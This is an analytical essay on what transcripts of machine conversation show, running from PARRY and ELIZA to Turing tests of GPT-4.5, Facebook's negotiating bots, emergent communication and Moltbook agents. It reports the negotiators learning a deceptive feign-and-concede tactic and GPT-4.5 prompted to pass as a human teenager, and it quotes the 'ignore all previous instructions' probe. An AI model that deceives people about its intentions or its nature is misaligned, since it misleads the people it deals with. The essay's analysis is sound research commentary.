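At Stanford, the psychiatrist Kenneth Colby built PARRY, a program that imitated a paranoid patient and later exchanged messages with an ELIZA-type program. Unlike ELIZA, PARRY tracked something like a mood, using three numbers for fear, anger and mistrust. It classified each sentence from the interviewer as malevolent, benevolent or neutral by looking for certain words and phrases. Insults raised its anger, threats raised its fear, and mistrust rose with both. Friendly or neutral remarks lowered the numbers. PARRY then used these numbers and the topic to pick a reply from lists of ready-made sentences. For example, when anger was high and the other two were moderate, it might choose "Do you know what you are doing?"

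In the first tests, eight psychiatrists each interviewed PARRY and a real paranoid patient by teletype, without knowing that one of them was a program. They rated every reply for paranoia and recorded their comments, some of which appear in Colby's draft chapter *Validation* (1974). A psychiatrist who believed he was talking to a paranoid man could mistake PARRY's failures to understand English for symptoms. One asked "How do you mean?", and when PARRY gave the nonsensical answer "Shouldn't I be?", he remarked that his question hadn't worked very well. When PARRY answered another question with an irrelevant statement about gangsters, he noticed that it did not follow, but suggested that the patient had become too defensive to answer directly. Hans's supporters had explained the horse's mistakes as pranks in the same way.

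Colby and his colleague Franklin Hilf then tested whether experts could identify the program if they knew there was one. They report the results in *Can Expert Judges, Using Transcripts of Teletyped Psychiatric Interviews, Distinguish Human Paranoid Patients...* (1972). They sent transcripts from the earlier interviews, one with PARRY and one with a patient, to 100 psychiatrists and 100 members of a computer scientists' association, and asked which was which. In a later test they used RANDOM-PARRY, a version that gave random replies regardless of what the interviewer had said.

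| Judges who replied | Transcripts compared | Right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Psychiatrists | PARRY and a patient | 21 of 41 (51%) |
| Computer scientists | PARRY and a patient | 32 of 67 (48%) |
| Psychiatrists | RANDOM-PARRY and a patient | 34 of 69 (49%) |

The computer scientists were right 48% of the time, though popular accounts often attribute this figure to psychiatrists. History of Information's *Kenneth Colby Develops PARRY, An Artificial Intelligence Program with "Attitude"* repeats the mistake in a quotation from Wikipedia. The same passage also wrongly states that 33 psychiatrists had to pick out the computers. They rated transcripts for paranoia, and at that stage nobody had told them that a computer was involved.

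Both percentages are close to chance, but the samples were small. The 95% confidence interval for the psychiatrists runs from about 36% to 66%, so the test could have missed some real ability to spot the program. The test also favored PARRY, because the judges could not ask their own questions and the interviewers whose transcripts they read had not been trying to expose a machine. A member of Colby's team had also corrected the interviewers' spelling mistakes before their messages reached the program. Colby and Hilf admitted that PARRY would fail if experts in both psychiatry and computing could interview it themselves.

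They nevertheless claimed that a simulation is successful, as far as the test can measure, when experts cannot distinguish it from the real thing. They also claimed that describing the structure of a successful simulation provides a theoretical explanation of the process it simulates. If so, two similar transcripts would be evidence that paranoid patients scan what people say for malevolence and respond according to their levels of fear, anger and mistrust. Patients may well do something like this, but the judges saw only sentences that PARRY's makers had written to sound paranoid, which could sound right whatever process selected them.

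### What the altered versions revealed

Psychiatrists were no better at distinguishing a patient from RANDOM-PARRY, which ignored every question, than from PARRY, which responded to them. The likelihood ratio between the two programs was therefore about 1, so passing as human gave almost no evidence about whether PARRY's internal states mattered. Colby himself wrote in the draft chapter that when a random model passes a test, "it strongly suggests the test is weak".

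Colby learned more by asking judges for detailed ratings. In *Multidimensional Analysis in Evaluating a Simulation of Paranoid Thought Processes*, Colby and Hilf (1973) sent pairs of transcripts to 400 psychiatrists and asked them to rate the replies on scales such as anger, delusions and failure to understand language. They rated PARRY as angrier, more suspicious and more bizarre than the patients, and worse at understanding the interviewer. They rated the patients as much more deluded, with an average of 3.06 against PARRY's 1.51. The experts' ratings showed Colby what was wrong with the imitation, even though they couldn't reliably say which speaker was the machine.

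Raters saw more thought disorder and bizarreness in RANDOM-PARRY than in PARRY, so PARRY's way of choosing replies made them more coherent. But the two programs did not differ significantly in how badly they seemed to understand language. Fewer than 70 raters took part in that comparison, so it could have missed a modest difference. Still, it doesn't support the idea that PARRY understood its interviewers better than RANDOM-PARRY, which ignored what they said.

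Colby had also built a weak and a strong version of PARRY. In the strong one, the emotional variables started higher and rose faster. Judges rated the strong version more paranoid than the patients and the weak version less paranoid. This is better evidence about the program's workings than the human-or-machine question could provide, because Colby changed something inside PARRY and predicted the effect. But only the strong version had delusions about the Mafia, and those alone might account for its higher ratings.

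Colby learned a good deal from these experiments about PARRY and where to improve it. He would have needed experiments on patients to find out whether they have anything like PARRY's variables.

### Turing's game and Block's lookup table

Colby's human-or-machine question came from the mathematician Alan Turing. In 1950 Turing proposed replacing the question "Can machines think?" with a game in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. If the interrogator cannot reliably tell, the machine passes. Turing chose conversation because it can cover almost any subject. His interrogator, unlike Colby's readers, can follow up a suspicious answer.

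The philosopher Ned Block argued in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) that even perfect conversation would not prove intelligence. People can type only a finite number of different conversations in an hour. Suppose a huge team of programmers listed all those in which one speaker's replies are sensible, perhaps by imagining what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. A simple machine could store the list. Each time the interrogator typed something, the machine would find a stored conversation that began with the exchange so far and print the next line. It would respond sensibly to anything, yet Block thought it would have "the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers had thought of every reply in advance.

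Block argued that producing sensible behaviour by looking it up in a list does not count as intelligence, so behaviour alone cannot show whether a machine is intelligent. He did not require the machine to work like a human brain, and thought it would be chauvinism to call Martians unintelligent merely because their minds worked differently.

The usual reply is that nobody could build the table. Suppose an interrogator chooses from only 1,000 possible remarks at each turn and takes 30 turns. The table would have to cover 1,000^30 = 10^90 conversations, but the observable universe contains only about 10^80 atoms. A machine that fits in a building and converses well must produce its replies by a method that needs far less storage, and that method might involve something we would call understanding.

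This reply doesn't refute Block, whose argument only needs the machine to be possible in principle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* explains that people use his example against the claim that some kinds of behaviour are logically sufficient for having a mind. Freire and colleagues note that Turing never said passing his game was logically sufficient for thought. If we treat a pass merely as evidence, a table that is impossible in practice gives us no reason to discount it. Block also worried, using ELIZA as his example, that an unintelligent program might fool gullible judges. That worry is much more relevant in practice.

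### GPT-4.5 as a nineteen-year-old

The cognitive scientists Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen have run a series of Turing tests that included ELIZA. *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (2024) explains why they included it: ELIZA's score helps to show whether a system did well because it imitates people expertly or because the interrogators were credulous. In their first study, *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (2023), interrogators judged one witness at a time. They took ELIZA for human in 22% of games, OpenAI's GPT-4 in 49.7%, and real people in only 66%.

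In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) used the harder, three-party game. An interrogator chatted with a person and a program side by side for up to five minutes, then chose the one they thought was human. The participants were 126 psychology students and 158 people from an online research platform, and the analysis covered 1,023 games.

The researchers gave OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and Meta's Llama 3.1 two sets of instructions. In both, they asked the model to convince the interrogator that it was human. In one, they also described a nerdy, introverted 19-year-old persona who uses slang, leaves out full stops and mostly answers in fewer than five words. According to the instructions, the persona has no "expansive world knowledge" and doesn't pretend to have any.

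Interrogators chose GPT-4.5 over the real person in 73% of games with the persona and 36% without it. Llama's score rose from 38% without the persona to 56% with it. ELIZA scored 23%, and the older GPT-4o, which the researchers tested only without the persona, scored 21%.

The GPT-4.5 result depended heavily on style, because the model was the same in both cases. Its persona also made evasive or uninformed replies less suspicious, much as ELIZA's and PARRY's had. A therapist can know nothing about boats, a paranoid patient can refuse to answer, and a bored teenager can type only four words. Most interrogators didn't press very hard. They made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%, and the reasons they gave most often for their verdicts were about how a witness wrote.

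Jones and Bergen accept that superficial style played a part, but argue that it cannot explain everything, since the model had to seem more human than a real person each time. I don't put much weight on this argument in a test of small talk, because an interrogator who judges by slang may pick the model over a real person if the model's slang is better.

The scores also show that the interrogators were not just guessing. Guessing would have made them right half the time, but against GPT-4.5 with the persona they were right only 27% of the time. They were responding to some real difference between the witnesses and drawing the wrong conclusion from it, much as the overlap rule led BERT to the wrong answer on misleading sentence pairs. Strictly speaking, then, GPT-4.5 was distinguishable from a person. Llama was less so, since it was judged human in 56% of games, although this figure combines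 45% among the students with 65% among the online participants.

Judges' failure to pick out a machine means more if they would have caught a poor imitation. Colby's judges did not catch RANDOM-PARRY, so their failure to identify PARRY means very little. Jones and Bergen's interrogators chose the real person over ELIZA in 77% of games, so a program that only turned their own words around would probably not have matched GPT-4.5's score. Their result is good evidence that GPT-4.5, with suitable instructions, could pass for a stranger in a short text chat, which is already enough to be useful to a swindler. It doesn't show whether the model could keep up the act for a week, or whether anything like a teenager's thinking lay behind the slang. A more determined interrogator might also have done better, since the most accurate ones said something bizarre or told the witness to ignore all previous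 instructions.

When judges correctly identify the machine, their verdict may tell us just as little about its abilities. GPT-4o could write computer programs and answer questions on thousands of subjects, yet it did no better in this test than ELIZA. Some interrogators judged ELIZA to be human because they didn't think an AI would be so rude.

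## When programs talk to each other

When two programs talk to each other, readers often say that the transcript "sounds like machines talking". They may mean that no human wrote the words, that the programs are passing information to each other, or that the programs understand each other. How a transcript sounds is weak evidence for any of these claims, even the claim that no human wrote it.

In *I Chat, Therefore I Am*, Thompson had two chatbots talk to each other for Discover magazine and presented the transcript as "the sound of two machines talking". The programs chose the order of the lines, but people had written most of them. One program, ALICE, chose from thousands of replies that its creator had written by hand. The other, Jabberwacky, reused things people had typed to it earlier. When Jabberwacky said that it was 53 years old, or that it shouldn't flirt with a robot, it was probably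 repeating an earlier visitor.

### PARRY meets the DOCTOR

On 18 September 1972, PARRY, Colby's program imitating a paranoid patient, exchanged messages with DOCTOR, an ELIZA-type therapist program. The ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, connected PARRY at Stanford to DOCTOR at the research company Bolt Beranek and Newman. The network engineer Vinton Cerf published the transcript in January 1973 as *PARRY Encounters the DOCTOR*, offering it "for your entertainment".

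Some of the conversation between PARRY and DOCTOR reads like a real quarrel. When PARRY output "You're entitled to your own opinion", DOCTOR responded "What makes you think I am entitled to my own opinion?" It used ELIZA's old method of swapping the pronouns and putting a stock phrase in front. The method is easier to see when it fails, as when DOCTOR responded to "It's clear to me if not to you" with "Do you think its likely that not to I?" It had evidently matched the keyword "if", taken the words after it, changed "you" to "I" and attached the result to a template. Later it matched the same keyword in "I will help you if I trust you" and responded "Do you wish that you trust I?"

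When DOCTOR found no keyword it could use, it worked through five stock replies in almost the same order each time. After PARRY printed a story about beating up a bookie and fearing his friends in the underworld, DOCTOR printed the next reply on its list, "What else would you like to discuss?"

PARRY was not much more attentive. It said "I went to the races" six times, in answer to five different remarks, and Cerf called it "the most persistent and patient paranoid I have ever encountered". But it also complained, correctly, that DOCTOR kept asking the same things. PARRY could have noticed the repetition, or it could equally have printed a ready-made complaint because its anger variable was high. The transcript doesn't show which. To find out, someone would have to give PARRY an interviewer who never repeated a question and see whether it complained anyway.

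That experiment may now be possible. In *PARRY Parries Again*, Shrager (2026) reports that Lars Brinkhoff, who restores old operating systems, got PARRY running in April 2026 from a 1974 copy of Stanford's system after adding three missing files. When the program starts, users can choose to see its emotional variables as they change. Rupert Lane, who had helped restore ELIZA, then ran a conversation between PARRY and Weizenbaum's original ELIZA, copying each line from one to the other by hand.

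Shrager calls this a "quasi-replication" because the DOCTOR of 1972 descended from a different version, which Bernie Cosell wrote in Lisp. A running version of Cosell's program also survives, so someone could stage a closer replication. The 2026 session confirms that the two kinds of program can keep a conversation going without human help, apart from the copying.

### Facebook's negotiators

In *Deal or No Deal?* (2017), Lewis, Yarats and colleagues at Facebook and Georgia Tech describe how they trained programs to bargain with each other. Two agents divide five to seven items, which are books, hats and balls. Each agent has private values for the items, adding up to 10 points. The agents exchange messages, then separately state what they agreed, and both score zero if their statements conflict. In one game against a person, a program valued the book at 6, the hat at 4 and the three balls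 at nothing, while the person valued the book at 3, the hat at 1 and each ball at 2. The program got the book and the hat for 10 points, and the person got the balls for 6.

The programs first learned to imitate 5,808 negotiations between people. The researchers then improved them by reinforcement learning, which makes a program more likely to repeat whatever earned it a high score. The score depended only on the final division of the items, so ungrammatical messages carried no penalty. If both programs are learning at once, a phrase can work if the partner has adapted to it, whatever it means to anyone else. Infosecurity Magazine's *Facebook Pulls the Plug as Two AIs Invent Their Own Language* quotes Dhruv Batra, one of the researchers, as saying there was "no reward to sticking to English language". He gave the example of saying "the" five times to ask for five copies of an item.

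The most famous lines came from two agents, Bob and Alice. Bob's message was "I can can I I everything else", and Alice's reply was "balls have zero to me to me to me", with "to me" repeated several more times. Kahn (2026), in *In Moltbook hysteria, former top Facebook researcher sees echoes of 2017 panic*, says that such phrases conveyed meaning efficiently, and translates a similar one as "I'll have three, and you have everything else."

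This may be right, but the transcript is weak evidence for it. In a longer excerpt reprinted by the Poetry Foundation, Bob repeats "i" five times in one message and three times in the next. Alice's two replies are identical except that one has "0" and the other "zero". If the number of repetitions was an offer, it had almost no effect on Alice's next reply, though it might still have affected Alice's final choice of deal. Lewis and colleagues report no test of these messages, so nobody can say with confidence whether they were a code or a by-product of training that had gone wrong.

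The researchers wanted programs that could negotiate with people, so they changed the training to let only one agent learn and kept its partner fixed as the version that imitated humans. An agent that abandoned English would then fail to negotiate with its partner. After every four rounds of reinforcement learning, they also gave the learning agent one round of training on the human dialogues.

About six weeks after the paper appeared, the press turned this adjustment into a scare story. The Telegraph reported that Facebook had shut down robots "after they invent their own language". The Register's *Facebook pulls plug on language-inventing chatbots?* (2017) collected other examples, including an Australian news programme that called it an "artificial intelligence emergency". Lewis told Snopes that "there was no panic, and the project hasn't been shut down". He pointed out that by the newspapers'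 standard, every researcher who stops a job on a computer is shutting down AI.

The Register went too far the other way when it dismissed the programs as "a pair of dumb bots". The versions that kept to English could negotiate. When the strongest one reached a deal with a person, it averaged 8.0 points to the person's 7.1, though it bargained so stubbornly that it reached a deal in only 57% of its games with people. Few of those people seemed to realise they were dealing with a machine. The idea of programs inventing a code isn't absurd either. Kahn notes that other researchers in 2017 had trained agents that developed simple languages of their own to coordinate on tasks.

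Some of the English was misleading as well. The strongest program often began a message with "Deal" or "I agree" and then made a counter-offer, which annoyed people. Lewis and colleagues suggest that it had learned from the human dialogues that such openings usually come just before the end of a negotiation. The programs also sometimes expressed interest in a worthless item and later "conceded" it. The researchers were less cautious about this habit, writing that their agents had "learnt to deceive", a skill they said requires a person to think about what someone else believes. Yet a program could learn this tactic simply because it raised the score. The transcripts show that the programs used the tactic and that it worked, but they don't show whether the programs represented anyone's beliefs.

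### Signalling and listening

Researchers who study how agents develop languages have a better way to approach the question about Bob and Alice. *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* (Lowe, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes two properties that are easy to confuse when reading a transcript. Positive signalling means that a message depends statistically on what the sender saw or does. Positive listening means that the message changes how the receiver behaves.

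Suppose a prize is equally likely to be in the left or the right box. Agent A sees where it is and sends agent B either "ba" or "du". A sends "ba" 90% of the time when the prize is on the left and "du" 90% of the time when it is on the right. B then opens a box and always finds the prize. Over 100 typical rounds, B opens the left box after 45 of the 50 "ba" messages and the right box after 45 of the 50 "du" messages. Someone reading the log would probably conclude that A was telling B where to look.

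A is certainly signalling. The standard measure of how much a message reveals is mutual information, which here is

0.9 × log₂(0.9 / 0.5) + 0.1 × log₂(0.1 / 0.5) ≈ 0.53 bits,

where 1 bit would mean that the message always revealed the right box. But suppose that B can also see the prize through a window and pays no attention to A. The log would look exactly the same. To find out, the experimenter has to swap the messages on their way to B.

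| Where the prize is | Message B receives | If B ignores A, it opens | If B relies on A, it opens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | "ba" | Left | Left |
| Left | "du" | Left | Right |
| Right | "du" | Right | Right |
| Right | "ba" | Right | Left |

If B ignores A, changing A's message doesn't change which box B opens, so positive listening is zero even though A's signals are informative. B's perfect score was a clue that it wasn't relying on A's messages, which were wrong 10% of the time. In a more complicated game, there might be no such clue.

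Lowe and colleagues found something similar in agents they had trained. Their agents exchanged messages and then each chose an action, with new random payoffs in every round. The messages were a good guide to their senders' next actions, which looked like communication. In the smallest version of the game, a score for this link between messages and actions averaged 0.202. The researchers then trained new agents, replacing their messages with random ones before their partners saw them. These agents could not have learned anything from each other's messages, yet the score was 0.198.

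The researchers also changed messages directly and checked whether the receiver's choices changed. In 89% of the smallest games and 99.9% of the largest, the change had practically no effect. The messages matched the senders' actions because each agent used the same internal layers to choose both. When the researchers gave the agents separate networks for speaking and acting, the score fell to 0.028.

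Experimenters who try this get a better test by swapping one ordinary message for another than by removing messages altogether, because a neural network may fail on unfamiliar input even if the missing part contained nothing useful. Correlation can also miss cases where B does use A's messages. Suppose B always makes the best response to A's message, but the best response depends on payoffs that change every round. Averaged over many rounds, A's messages and B's actions will seem unrelated, even though B relies on every message.

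People also disagree about what should count as listening. *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (2020) follows Lowe and colleagues in asking whether a message affects the receiver's states and behaviour. The survey *Emergent Language* (2024) also counts a receiver that processes a message and then rejects it. That is reasonable, since people often listen to advice and ignore it, but an experimenter would have to look inside such a receiver, not just watch its actions, to tell it from one that never processed the message.

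A program can clearly listen to another and still be far from understanding it. DOCTOR easily passes the test for listening. If PARRY had said "You're entitled to your own hat" instead of "opinion", DOCTOR would presumably have asked what made PARRY think it was entitled to its own hat. DOCTOR's reply depended on PARRY's message, but DOCTOR understood neither word.

### A code that people designed

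In February 2025, a video of a voice assistant calling a hotel to arrange a wedding spread widely online. Another voice assistant answered, and when it turned out that both were AI systems, they switched from English to chirps. Many viewers found this sinister, and the chirps sounded more like machines talking than Bob and Alice's messages did.

The sounds were an ordinary data protocol. Boris Starkov and Anton Pidkuiko built the demonstration, called GibberLink, at a hackathon in London, and instructed the assistants to switch to it when both sides were AI. The protocol came from ggwave, an existing open-source library that encodes text as tones, much as old modems and fax machines encoded data. Anyone with the library can turn the tones back into text, and the video showed the English sentences on the screen.

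GibberLink is therefore almost the reverse of the Facebook case, in which Bob and Alice used English words but nobody established what, if anything, the words meant. GibberLink's chirps sounded nothing like speech, but they encoded plain English by a method that its designers had published. Altering the tones would have changed the words the other assistant received, so the chirps did carry information. Viewers could learn only about the encoding from how strange the chirps sounded.

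### Language models left to themselves

When people let two copies of a language model talk with no task, the conversation often drifts. The best-known case comes from Anthropic's 2025 report on its model Claude Opus 4. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (Ko and Geiping, 2026) states that more than 90% of such conversations moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude and then to symbols and very few words. Anthropic called this the "spiritual bliss" attractor, borrowing the mathematical term for a state a system tends to settle into.

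Claude is not the only model whose conversations with itself turn spiritual or symbolic. In *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026) had seven models talk to copies of themselves for 60 messages, starting from "Hello!" and an open-ended prompt. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3 235B reached the spiritual or symbolic stage within the first half and stayed there. Grok 4.3, GPT-4.1 nano and Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly did not. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also judged where that stage began, even though it was one of the models that reached it. But the claim here is about the wording of the conversations, which a model can classify reasonably well.

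Conversations with a set subject also drift, but to other places. Ko and Geiping had copies of the same model debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns. They turned each message into a list of numbers representing its content and style, and compared where the debates ended. Each model's debates typically ended in their own region. For example, Claude Haiku 4.5 often commented on the conversation itself, while Grok 4.1 stayed argumentative. The pattern held when the researchers removed the assigned sides and, for selected models, when they repeated the runs. So models don't all seem to talk the same way when left alone.

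One explanation, which Ko and Geiping attribute to the writer Scott Alexander, is that small biases build up. A model trained to be warm and agreeable answers a friendly message with a slightly friendlier one, and its copy does the same. If every message were 5% friendlier than the last, the sixtieth would be about 18 times as friendly as the first. A person would normally break the cycle by changing the subject.

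Other researchers emphasize more the assistant character that developers train into a model. They argue that training leaves this character vague, and that when it has no human to respond to, it defaults to whatever training reinforced most.

*Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing* (2025) is more ambitious. It used prompts that kept models attending to their own processing. Models from the GPT, Claude and Gemini families regularly described having experiences under these prompts, and these descriptions were more alike than the models' descriptions of other states. The paper connects this result with theories that treat self-reference as central to consciousness, and with Claude's conversations with itself.

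The evidence fits the first two explanations at least as well. If biases build up between partners, changing the partner should change where the conversation goes, and Ko and Geiping found that it did. When they paired different models, GPT-4.1 nano moved about two thirds of the way towards its partner's usual region, while Claude Haiku moved only about a quarter of the way. But this would also happen if each model had a default character that a partner could shift. Lopez-Sola and colleagues suggest that the bliss state reflects the dynamics of dialogue itself, since models reach it from different starting points. Training seems to matter too, since three models mostly stayed out of it.

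The reports of experience are harder to weigh. Models from different companies have learned from much of the same human writing about meditation, consciousness and thinking machines, so we would expect them to give similar descriptions whether or not they experience anything. The similarity is therefore little evidence either way, and settling the question would take a different kind of evidence.

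Two copies of a model with the same prompt start with the same information, so they have none to exchange. Their messages can still have effects. Lopez-Sola and colleagues placed finished dialogues before harmful requests and found that the models then answered more safely, with the largest gains after dialogues that had reached the bliss state. The spiritual content may not explain this difference, because the bliss dialogues came mostly from different models than the others did, and with DeepSeek V4 Flash a conversation about arithmetic also made attacks less successful. The researchers accept that much of the benefit may come from having a long, settled conversation.

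### When a person sounds like a chatbot

People now also say that a student's essay or a colleague's email "sounds like ChatGPT". In some settings, such judgments about who wrote something are wrong very often. In Jones and Bergen's 2025 Turing test, for example, interrogators usually mistook the real person for the machine when the alternative was GPT-4.5 with its teenage persona.

Those were short chats with a model that was trying to pass as human. Practised readers can do much better with longer texts. Jenna Russell, Marzena Karpinska and Mohit Iyyer reported in 2025 that the majority vote of five people who often used language models for writing misclassified only 1 of 300 articles. Most of the automatic detectors in the study did worse. Readers who rarely used such models did little better than guessing, so a person's confidence that they can recognise AI writing means little unless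 someone has checked their accuracy.

An accurate detector can still produce many false accusations. Suppose 50 essays out of 1,000 are machine-written, and a detector flags 90% of the machine-written essays and 2% of the human ones. It will flag 45 machine-written essays and 19 human ones, so about 30% of the accused students will have written their own essays. If no student used a chatbot, every flag will be false. False accusations also become more likely if people pick up phrases from the chatbots they read every day, because human writing then looks more like a chatbot's.

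Some people go further and conclude that humans think as language models do. Capraro (2026) calls this belief "LLMorphism" when it rests only on the resemblance between human and model language. He suggests two reasons why it might spread. People who notice that a model's sentences resemble their own may assume that the underlying processes are alike too. They also pick up words such as "prompting", "hallucination" and "training data", and begin to use them to describe their own minds, as earlier generations did with terms from hydraulics and computers.

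He mainly argues that similar language does not imply similar thinking. People learn and use language with bodies, needs, memories and obligations to others, while a model learns statistical regularities in text. He accepts some comparisons, since people also predict, imitate and recombine what they have learned, but he thinks it is a mistake to turn these partial similarities into a general account of the human mind.

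Capraro is right that the inference fails, because different processes can produce similar sentences, just as different drums can sound alike. But this doesn't show that people and models do produce sentences in different ways. A person's body and obligations clearly affect why they speak, but the brain might still choose the next word by something close to prediction. Psychologists would have to study that directly, and they could accept part of the idea without treating a person as only a text generator.

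Capraro also hypothesizes that the belief could do harm. For example, a doctor who thinks of patients mainly as sources of text could underestimate the illness of someone who describes it fluently while visibly getting worse. He says there is not yet any direct evidence of how common LLMorphism is or what effects it has.

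## Moltbook: a society of agents, or the look of one

In late January 2026 a forum called Moltbook opened for AI agents, with humans "welcome to observe". An agent here is a language model connected to software that lets it act, for example by editing files, sending messages or posting on a website. Moltbook worked much like Reddit, with agents posting, commenting, voting and setting up communities for particular topics. Within days, readers were sharing posts that preached a new religion, debated whether AI is conscious and declared humanity obsolete.

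### How a post got onto the site

Most of the agents ran on OpenClaw, a free program that people install on their own computers as a personal assistant. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) describes how such an agent joined. Its owner installed a file of instructions, which added Moltbook to the agent's "heartbeat", a checklist it runs through at regular intervals. At each visit the agent downloaded another file from Moltbook's server and followed its instructions to check the feed and perhaps comment or post. Visits were about four hours apart until 5 February, when Moltbook changed the interval to 30 minutes.

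Owners could steer their agents as much as they liked. In *Best Of Moltbook*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander supposed that some owners let their agents post about anything, some named a topic and some supplied the exact words. He thought the comments came too fast for people to have written them all, and his own agent wrote similar ones when he asked it to take part. A few days later, in *Moltbook*, on the same blog, he looked for the instructions that owners had given and found only a handful, most of which amounted to "go viral" or "be provocative".

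People could also impersonate agents. Ning Li (2026) recounts in *The Moltbook Illusion* that security researchers found Moltbook's database open to anyone. It showed about 17,000 human accounts behind a claimed 1.5 million agents, and journalists reported that the flaw let a person post as any agent. Some famous posts never appeared on Moltbook. According to Platformer's *Five ways of thinking about Moltbook*, many of the most popular posts about Moltbook on X were fake. One showed a test that agents had supposedly devised to keep humans out, which required 10,000 clicks in under a second.

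### What observers concluded

The religion was called Crustafarianism, and its first post announced that the "Church of Molt" was open and had 63 seats left for prophets. In one of the most popular early posts, an agent complained in Chinese that it kept forgetting things and had registered a second account because it forgot the first. Elon Musk called Moltbook "the very early stages of the singularity". Andrej Karpathy, a former head of AI at Tesla, called it "one of the most incredible sci-fi takeoff-adjacent things" he had seen.

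Others read similar posts and were unimpressed. *Welcome to Moltbook* described them as "normal and imitative and performative". Alexander called the site "a perfectly bent mirror where everyone can see what they want". Reddit is a major source of training data, so language models should be good at writing like its users, whether or not the agents have any other features of a community. The style of the posts could not settle the argument, and researchers turned to other evidence, starting with when the agents posted.

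### Li's timing test

Li reasoned that an agent left alone would post at fairly regular intervals, because its heartbeat is regular. An owner who tells it to post something now breaks the rhythm. Li measured this with the coefficient of variation of the gaps between an agent's posts:

coefficient of variation = standard deviation of the gaps / mean gap

Suppose one agent leaves gaps of 4, 5, 4 and 3 hours. The mean is 4 hours. The average squared difference from the mean is (0 + 1 + 0 + 1) / 4 = 0.5, and its square root, the standard deviation, is about 0.71 hours. The coefficient of variation is 0.71 / 4, or about 0.18.

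A second agent leaves gaps of half an hour, half an hour, 1 hour and 14 hours. The mean gap is also 4 hours, but the average squared difference is (12.25 + 12.25 + 9 + 100) / 4, or about 33.4. The standard deviation is about 5.8 hours and the coefficient about 1.44. Li would class the first agent as autonomous and the second as under human influence.

Li collected 226,938 posts and 447,043 comments by 55,932 agents over fourteen days, but used only the posts for this test, since agents may comment in reaction to others at any time. The test also required at least five posts per agent, which left 9,838 agents.

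| Coefficient of variation | Li's interpretation | Agents | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.3 | Autonomous, very regular | 584 | 5.9% |
| 0.3 to 0.5 | Autonomous, regular | 926 | 9.4% |
| 0.5 to 1.0 | Unclear | 2,941 | 29.9% |
| 1.0 to 2.0 | Human influence, irregular | 3,722 | 37.8% |
| Above 2.0 | Human influence, very irregular | 1,665 | 16.9% |

The autonomous share is therefore 15.3% of the agents that Li could classify, which excludes the 82% of Moltbook agents that posted too rarely.

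For each of six stories that had spread outside the site, Li then found the first post that contained certain keywords and looked up its author's class. The first posts about consciousness, Crustafarianism and cryptocurrency all came from irregular agents. The first anti-human post came from an agent in the unclear class, and the test could not classify the other two authors. Li concluded that people had driven most of these stories, and that none began with a clearly autonomous agent.

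### Why irregular timing is weak evidence

An agent can post irregularly without human intervention, because its instructions let it decide at each visit whether to post. If it visits every four hours and posts at random on half of its visits, the gaps between posts will be multiples of four hours, and the coefficient will tend towards √(1 − 0.5), or about 0.71. Li's test would classify this agent as unclear. To score below 0.5, it would have to post on more than three quarters of its visits.

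Changes to the site could push an agent that followed its instructions exactly into the human class. An agent that posted every four hours for 40 hours, and then every half hour for another 40 after the instructions changed, would score about 1.24. The site also shut down after the security breach, for 44 hours according to Li, although the times in the paper are about 68 hours apart. An agent with 20 gaps of exactly four hours and one of 68 hours would score about 1.9. Li describes removing gaps of under a second, but does not mention removing the gap left by the shutdown.

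This problem also affects Li's main check on the method. After the shutdown, owners had to log their agents in again, and 87.7% of the agents that posted in the first six hours were irregular, against 36.9% overall. Li took this to mean that agents under human control came back first. But any agent that had posted before the shutdown and then returned would have a very long gap between posts, which could by itself get it classified as irregular. Elsewhere, however, Li writes that the heartbeat agents resumed first.

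The length of the period also matters a great deal. When Li repeated the test on windows of about three days, the autonomous share was 9.2% before the shutdown, 47.9% just after it and 39.3% later. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 99 of the 100 busiest agents were irregular, though many acted less than a minute apart, which suggests automation. They counted comments as well as posts, so their result does not directly contradict Li's, but it shows that a machine can act very irregularly.

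The finding about the viral stories is weaker than it sounds. Only four of the six first authors could be classified. If a story were equally likely to start with any classifiable agent, there would be about a 51% chance (0.847⁴) that none of the four was autonomous. Keywords such as "existence" also pick up posts that have little to do with the story. For example, the first "consciousness" post was about error correction in quantum computing, neuroscience and AI.

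The first version of Li's paper counted only the three irregular authors as evidence of human origin. The later version adds the anti-human posts, because their share of all posts fell from 0.43% to 0.06% after the shutdown. But the phrase "my human" also became about a quarter as common, and Li attributes that phrase to Moltbook's instructions. A fall after the shutdown therefore does not distinguish human prompting from other causes.

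Li also argues from style, writing that the announcement of the Church of Molt "bears the hallmarks of human creative composition". Li criticises people who saw machine consciousness in the posts for the same mistake. A language model can easily write an absurd religious announcement. The owner of the agent that founded the religion said it did so "while I slept", but Alexander doubted this.

Li acknowledges having no posts of known origin to check the method against. Without them, nobody can say how much more often prompted agents post irregularly than unprompted ones. The open database and the evidence of impersonation are good reasons to distrust any single post. The timing test only roughly estimates how many agents ran on an undisturbed schedule, and it cannot show that a person wrote a particular story.

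### Did the agents change one another?

Thousands of agents posting side by side would not necessarily be a society, even if no human had interfered. In *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, Li, Li and Zhou (2026), from the University of Maryland and Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, tested whether taking part in Moltbook changed the agents. They turned posts into numbers to compare their meaning, much as Ko and Geiping did with debates.

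The researchers first tested whether agents learned from votes. They divided each agent's posts into consecutive groups of, for example, ten, and picked out the 30% with the best scores and the 30% with the worst. If the agents were learning, the next group should resemble the best-scoring posts more and the worst-scoring posts less. Neither effect was larger than when the researchers shuffled the scores at random.

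They also compared each post an agent commented on with the agent's own posts from before and after the comment. The agent's later posts moved no closer to that post than to a random post from the same day. They call this "interaction without influence".

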